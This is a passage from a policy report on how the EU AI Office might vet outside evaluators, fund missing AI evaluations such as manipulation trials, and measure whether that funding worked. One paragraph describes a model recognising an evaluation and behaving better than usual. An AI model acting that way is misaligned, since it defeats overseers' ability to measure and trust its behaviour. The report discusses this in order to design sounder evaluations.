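The AI Office has begun by setting standards for the people who run tests. At its workshop in July 2026, it proposed to score the qualifications and independence of the outside evaluators that companies hire. The European Commission chose the workshop's participants for their experience evaluating the most capable models or their published work on governance.

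The AI Office published its report on the workshop on 21 October. The report gives the office's current views, which may change. To score well on qualification under the proposal, an evaluator would need to know the subject, such as biology or cybersecurity, and be skilled at evaluating models for systemic risk. The proposal does not cover the scientific panel that advises the office or the independent experts whom the European Commission can appoint to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission describes the reaction as positive, with some concerns. Participants asked for clarifications and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and managerial independence.

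In November the European Commission asked for proposals on embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for an extended period. The workshop planned for January 2027 will discuss whether these evaluators should have public qualification tiers, who should grade them and how to count experience covered by confidentiality agreements. It will also consider what evaluators may publish and when a company may delay or redact their findings.

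The proposals the Commission cites as examples include AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. It says AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. It also says each company should admit several evaluation organisations and let them report their disagreements.

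These conditions would prevent the most obvious conflicts, but an evaluator may also hope for future work. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises a separate, longer set of rules from the same forum. He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the rules can't stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. He is a harsh critic and considers the forum's members too close to the industry, but his point about access is hard to refute. The AI Office could weaken that influence by choosing the evaluator itself or guaranteeing access for a fixed number of future models.

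A scoring system for evaluators could create demand of its own. If companies had to hire evaluators with high scores, more people would probably train for the work and fewer firms would accept awkward contracts. But the system would not create tests that don't exist yet. A well-qualified and fully independent team can still use a benchmark that measures the wrong thing, so the office also needs a way to judge the evaluations themselves.

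### Where the comparison breaks down

AI changes much faster than air or human skin. The cosmetics tests took two to seven years to go from endorsement to an OECD guideline, while models saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath within 14 months of its launch. A fixed set of questions could be useless by the time a committee accepted it. The AI Office would do better to accept a procedure, with rules for replacing the questions and checking their difficulty, and to let the acceptance expire after a year or so unless somebody shows that the test still works.

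AI developers also control access to the models evaluators need to measure. A scientist can put an air monitor on a street without asking the nearest factory, and a laboratory can usually buy the chemical it wants to test, but an evaluator needs the developer's permission to study an unreleased model. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not specify what that means in practice. A regulator that requires a measurement therefore has to define what access evaluators get. Otherwise, a company can comply by giving them just enough access to run a weak test.

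AI regulators often have no later outcome to check a test against, and this is the hardest difference from other fields to overcome. Researchers studying particle pollution had death records, and cancer researchers eventually learn how long patients live. For cyber offence, a regulator could compare test results with attacks that happen after a model's release, but it would often not know which model the attackers used. For loss of control, the outcome that would confirm a test is the disaster the test is meant to help prevent.

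The replacement of animal tests is the closest parallel to AI evaluation, because ECVAM also had to check new tests against imperfect old ones. But two tests can agree because they share a flaw, and AI tests can have one that chemical tests don't, because a model may recognise an evaluation and behave better than usual. Until researchers can rule that out, the AI Office should treat a bad result on a loss-of-control test as a reason to act, but should not clear a model because of a good one.

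## Choosing a mechanism for one missing evaluation and judging whether it worked

A regulator that has specified a missing evaluation and knows why nobody has built it still has to choose how to fund it. It can use what it already knows to narrow the choice. In *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026) ask whether a funder can describe the problem, specify a successful solution and identify the most capable teams.

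A funder that can do all three can use a project grant or a procurement contract. A funder that can specify the solution but doesn't know who could produce it can offer a prize or a purchase commitment, which lets capable teams come forward. For a funder that knows the right teams but can't specify the solution, Clancy and colleagues favour research contracts or an actively managed programme, so that researchers can change course as they learn.

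Clancy and colleagues give AI safety as an example of a problem that a policymaker can describe without knowing how to verify a solution. That is fair for AI safety as a whole, but a regulator that wants one measurement only has to say what would make that measurement good enough. They leave it to future work to test whether programmes that follow their framework do better. The framework also assumes that the funder is right that the goal is worth paying for, so a regulator has to add some questions of its own.

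### Six questions

The first two questions come first because the answers may show that the regulator shouldn't fund a test yet.

1. Has the regulator said how it will use the result? If not, it should do so before spending much, since an announcement is cheap and gives companies a reason to invest. If it has, and a method already exists, a legal requirement or a purchase commitment may be enough. Demand can't replace research, though. In 2007 an American law required fuel suppliers to use growing amounts of biofuel. Corn ethanol met its targets because producers already knew how to make it, but ethanol from the fibrous parts of plants fell far short.

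2. Is the obstacle money, access or an undefined concept? If it is money, the remaining questions decide how to spend it. If it is access, the regulator should use its legal powers or an in-house team. An undefined concept calls for a small contract to propose a definition, which the regulator then adopts or changes.

3. Can the regulator specify success in advance? If it can, it can use a prize, a bounty, a purchase commitment or a fixed-price contract. If it can't, a grant or an in-house team is safer.

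4. Can entrants bear the cost of failing? A bounty or prize works if an attempt takes a few days. If it takes thousands of participants, the regulator should pay in advance, or at least after each completed stage. NASA used payments by stage to develop supply flights to the International Space Station, which helped less wealthy companies such as SpaceX to take part.

5. Must the test stay secret? Secrecy favours an in-house team or a contract with a vetted supplier. If only the questions are sensitive, the regulator can fund the method openly and keep the questions to itself.

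6. Is the measurement needed once or every year? A grant, prize or contract can produce a single result. A yearly measurement needs a shared test programme, a permanent team or a contract that covers later rounds.

The answers may favour different mechanisms for different parts of the work, as they do for harmful manipulation.

### An illustrative £2 million for harmful manipulation

The AI Office hasn't said what evidence of manipulation it would accept, and manipulation still needs a working definition. Once the office has a definition and has decided what evidence it would accept, it can specify fairly well what would count as success. Few research groups could pay for a trial themselves, and new models will need testing every year. The topics have to stay secret only until each trial ends.

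The budget below is invented and covers one language. It assumes that participants in an eight-week trial get £25 each instead of the £10 used in earlier examples, and that a fifth of them drop out but still get paid.

| Item | Sum | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Contract for the specification | £100,000 | Two researchers for six months, meetings with experts and a small pilot |
| Grants for three human trials | £765,000 | For each trial, £153,000 for about 6,100 participants and £102,000 for staff and software |
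| Bounty for conversation scenarios | £100,000 | £300 for each of 200 scenarios, plus £40,000 to check them |
| Two yearly repeats | £740,000 | For each year, £306,000 for participants and £64,000 for staff |
| Assessment of the programme | £95,000 | A part-time analyst for three years |
| Reserve | £200,000 | Most of the cost of replacing a failed trial |
| Total | £2,000,000 | |

The specification comes first because three trials with different definitions could produce results that nobody can compare. It also has to explain how a small, harmless effect in a trial relates to a serious one in the world. Akbulut and colleagues point out that Article 5 of the AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to, but researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment. Their own trials used invented charities, investment funds and food supplements,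 and they told participants the truth afterwards. The contractor can save some money by adapting the protocols that Akbulut and colleagues published.

The regulator needs two usable trials to know whether a second laboratory gets the same result. If each trial has a 70% chance of being usable, as assumed earlier for an experienced group, two grants would produce two usable trials only 49% of the time. Three grants would produce at least two 78% of the time, which is why the regulator would pay for a third. These figures assume the trials fail independently. If participants easily notice what the chatbot is doing, all three trials could fail together, so the contractor should run the pilot before the regulator awards any grants.

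The grants should go to groups that already run persuasion experiments. Attracting other groups would cost more, and *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that research may have less impact when targeted funding draws teams away from their familiar areas.

A bounty suits the scenarios because each one is small, consisting of a topic, a hidden goal and instructions for the model. Many people could write one in a day, and a large collection keeps the result from depending on two or three topics. Reviewers should test the scenarios on people as well as on simulated users. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in simulated conversations than in real ones, so a scenario that looks powerful in simulation may have little effect in a trial with people.

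Each yearly repeat would test three new models against a shared control group, with new participants and unused scenarios. Staff would cost less than in the first trials because the software and procedures would already exist. The regulator should release the £740,000 for repeats only if the results of at least two of the original trials agree. If they don't, it would do better to spend some of that money on finding out why. If the repeats work, someone will need to fund them at £370,000 a year once the £2 million is spent.

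The total is fairly high for one measurement. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $1.7 million over two years for a benchmark of how well language models evaluate, replicate and conduct scientific research, and $517,693 for a data science benchmark. Neither grant was for measuring a model's effect on people.

### Did the research agenda move?

An increase in the number of manipulation tests after three years would not prove that the regulator's mechanism worked, because the number might have risen anyway. Safety benchmarks for AI agents increased from two in 2023 to 40 by early 2026, although no regulator had steered researchers towards them. The research and consulting company Abt Global (2024) describes the same mistake in innovation contests, where managers often treat the award of a prize as proof that the contest worked.

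The assessment therefore has to estimate what would have happened without the programme. One method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in the funded category with the change in similar categories that got no funding. The numbers here are invented:

| | Tests before | Tests after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded category | 6 | 15 | +9 |
| Average of similar unfunded categories | 5 | 10 | +5 |

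The estimated effect is 9 − 5 = 4 tests. The other five new tests would probably have appeared anyway.

This calculation assumes that without the money, both categories would have gained the same number of tests. If they would have grown by the same percentage, the funded category would have doubled from 6 to 12, and the effect would be 3. The analyst can check which assumption better fits earlier years, and should choose one before counting.

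The numbers are so small that chance matters too. If the comparison were a single category and new tests appeared independently at random, the 95% confidence interval for the effect would run from about −3 to 11. Using several comparison categories would narrow the interval, but results from one funded category could rarely be strong evidence.

### What could make the estimate wrong

Researchers may relabel their work to qualify for a grant, for example by putting "manipulation" in the title of a benchmark on persuasive writing. If two of the 15 tests were relabelled this way, the estimated effect would fall from 4 to 2. The analyst can reduce this problem by removing titles and funding statements, then asking experts to classify each test by what it measures.

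The programme may also pay for projects that would have happened anyway. The comparison allows for growth across all the categories, but the funder may have picked one that was about to grow faster than the rest. Before awarding a grant, the regulator could ask independent forecasters how likely the test is to be developed with and without the money. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* gives an example. It puts the chance that at least two unaffiliated groups would build on or cite new research by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, at 37% with no money from the donor and 59% with the full $820,000. Nobody can check both forecasts for the same project, but the regulator can compare the no-funding forecasts for proposals it rejects with what those applicants go on to do.

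Credit for a new test is harder to assign when the organisation that built it has several funders. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights both work on the EU's biological-risk contract, and Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* also lists both. AI companies and charities finance that fund, which has more than $10 million. If either organisation produces a good test, the EU and the fund could each count it as their own success.

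Finally, the programme may take effort from other safety topics. Suppose one team drops a test in an unfunded category to apply for the manipulation money. Without the programme, the unfunded category would have gained 6 tests, reaching 11 instead of 10. The programme's real effect on manipulation is then 9 − 6 = 3 tests, and one test was lost elsewhere, so the net gain is 2. The regulator may accept this if it needs the new test more than the lost one, but it should still check whether the loss came from another row on its own list of missing measurements.

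### Staggering the funded categories

A regulator missing several kinds of evaluation can learn more by funding them in different years. Analysts can then compare the kinds already funded with those still waiting, and see whether work on each one grows after it is funded. The English farming society made a similar comparison possible by rotating its prize categories.

A regulator would do best to draw the order of funding at random. Suppose it funds four categories in four successive years, and each category grows fastest in a different year. If funding made no difference, the order of those peaks would match the order of funding only one time in 24. A match would therefore be much stronger evidence that funding worked than a rise in one category.

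The analyst shouldn't compare a newly funded category with one that was funded earlier. If the earlier category is still growing because of its grants, the effect on the later one will look too small. Unless the regulator leaves at least one category unfunded, the analysis has to stop when the last one is funded, because there will be nothing left to compare it with.

Researchers who know the order may delay work until their category's turn, as the farming society's inventors may have done. A regulator also can't reasonably leave an urgent danger unmeasured for three years to get a cleaner comparison. It can fund the urgent category first and draw lots to set the order of the others.

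### Assessments of other research programmes

Such comparisons are common in research policy, but experiments are rare. Frontier Economics' *Rapid Evidence Review of Counterfactual Methodologies to Evaluate Research & Innovation Programmes* (2024) identified more than 140 studies and examined 30 in detail. Despite a targeted search, it found only one randomised trial of a research or innovation programme. Difference-in-differences was the most common method. Small samples were a general problem. Evaluators may also need permission to collect data on rejected applicants.

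A funder can easily get that permission by asking for it on the application form. AISI received more than 300 applications for its systemic safety programme and awarded 20 grants, so it could have followed many rejected applicants.

Rejected applicants alone are not a good enough comparison group. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, studied 21 targeted calls from a Swedish foundation, which funded about 12% of 1,234 applications. They used software to measure how closely scientists' papers matched the text of each call, from five years before the call to five years after. They then compared applicants with similar scientists who hadn't applied.

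Applicants moved towards the topic by 12.3% of a standard deviation more than non-applicants. For unsuccessful applicants the figure was 11.6%, and there was no significant difference between them and the winners. Preparing an application may have given people ideas and collaborators that they kept without the grant, or they may already have been moving towards the topic. In the published version, *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (2026), Mancuso and Broström say they have not definitively separated the two explanations.

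Comparing only winners with rejected applicants would have shown no effect on what people studied, even if the calls had changed what both groups studied. A regulator should therefore follow both groups and similar researchers who never applied.

It should also keep following them after their grants end. *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?* (Madsen and Nielsen, 2024) matched 10,475 British researchers who had won either targeted or open grants. Those with targeted grants changed their research interests more, but both groups tended to drift back afterwards. The evidence from American medical research is mixed. According to Mancuso and Broström, Myers's 2020 study found that grant winners' papers at first closely matched the NIH's request but became less similar to it again within a few years. Myers's 2024 slides, however, describe the changes of direction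 as persistent.

RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* is even more sceptical. RoRI, an institute that studies research, compared targeted and open grants in Norway and Switzerland and found no clear evidence that targeted grants caused larger shifts in research. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but the researchers' work as a whole changed less. A funder that counts only papers that acknowledge its grants will therefore tend to overestimate its influence. RoRI cautions that targeted programmes vary widely and that their effects may not appear in publications.

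Very large programmes can increase the volume of research on a topic. In 2004 California allocated $3 billion over ten years to stem cell research. *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* compares the state with a synthetic control, which is usually a weighted mix of other places whose record before the policy closely matches that of the funded place. California produced 20% more stem cell publications than its synthetic control, with little sign of a change in their average quality. The method suits a single large programme, but it needs many years of good data, and AI evaluations may be too new to provide enough.

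### Assessments of AI safety funding

No published assessment of AI safety funding seems to have used a comparison group. The terms of the AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund require grant holders to report progress against performance measures. These reports can show whether a project is on schedule, but not whether it would have happened without the grant.

Sempere (2021), *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, is one early outside review of 23 grants from a charitable fund whose recipients included people working on AI safety. Sempere judged that 11 had done at least as well as expected and six had done worse. There was very little information about the other six, which had received 36% of the money. Sempere alone made the ratings, using brief online searches, and some projects turned out to have produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. A regulator can avoid this problem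 by making the final payment depend on a short public record of what the project produced, including failures.

Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for agent benchmarks has a better record of use. Open Philanthropy awarded $25 million in grants before closing the call in July 2024. According to Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected to play*, the British and American institutes used two of the funded benchmarks, LAB-Bench for biology research and Cybench for hacking, to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

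Those tests reached the people who needed them, but Cybench also won a SafeBench prize, so two programmes can claim credit for it. A government can also use a test and still lack the measurement it needs. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat humans in two of LAB-Bench's five categories, and that Cybench doesn't directly test some of the most dangerous hacking skills.

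### Measuring use

The regulator should judge a programme by how people use its tests as well as by how many it produces. Any single measure of use can mislead, so the regulator needs more than one.

| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators' decisions | Decisions that cite the result, and whether a different result would have changed them | A regulator may cite a test because it paid for it |
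| Adoption by developers | Companies that run the test without a legal duty to, and what they change afterwards | Companies prefer tests that flatter their models |
| Independent replication | Whether another laboratory gets a similar result with new participants | Both laboratories may make the same mistake |
| Agreement with real incidents | Whether models with worse results are involved in more confirmed incidents per user | Many incidents stay hidden, and popular models get more scrutiny |

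Replication is the easiest to define in advance. With the sample in the draft specification, each trial of covert manipulation has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The difference between two trials has a margin of about 2 points, so the regulator could treat results as consistent if they differ by less than that. About one pair in 20 would differ by more even if both laboratories ran their trials correctly.

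Real incidents will be much harder to use because investigators may confirm only a few covert influence campaigns a year, which is too few to validate a score. But even one serious campaign that used a model with a good evaluation result should lead the regulator to re-examine the trial.

The regulator should write down what would count as failure before it awards the first grant, when nobody yet has a result to defend. For the £2 million programme, it could stop the yearly repeats if no two laboratories agree, or if two rounds pass without the results informing any decision.
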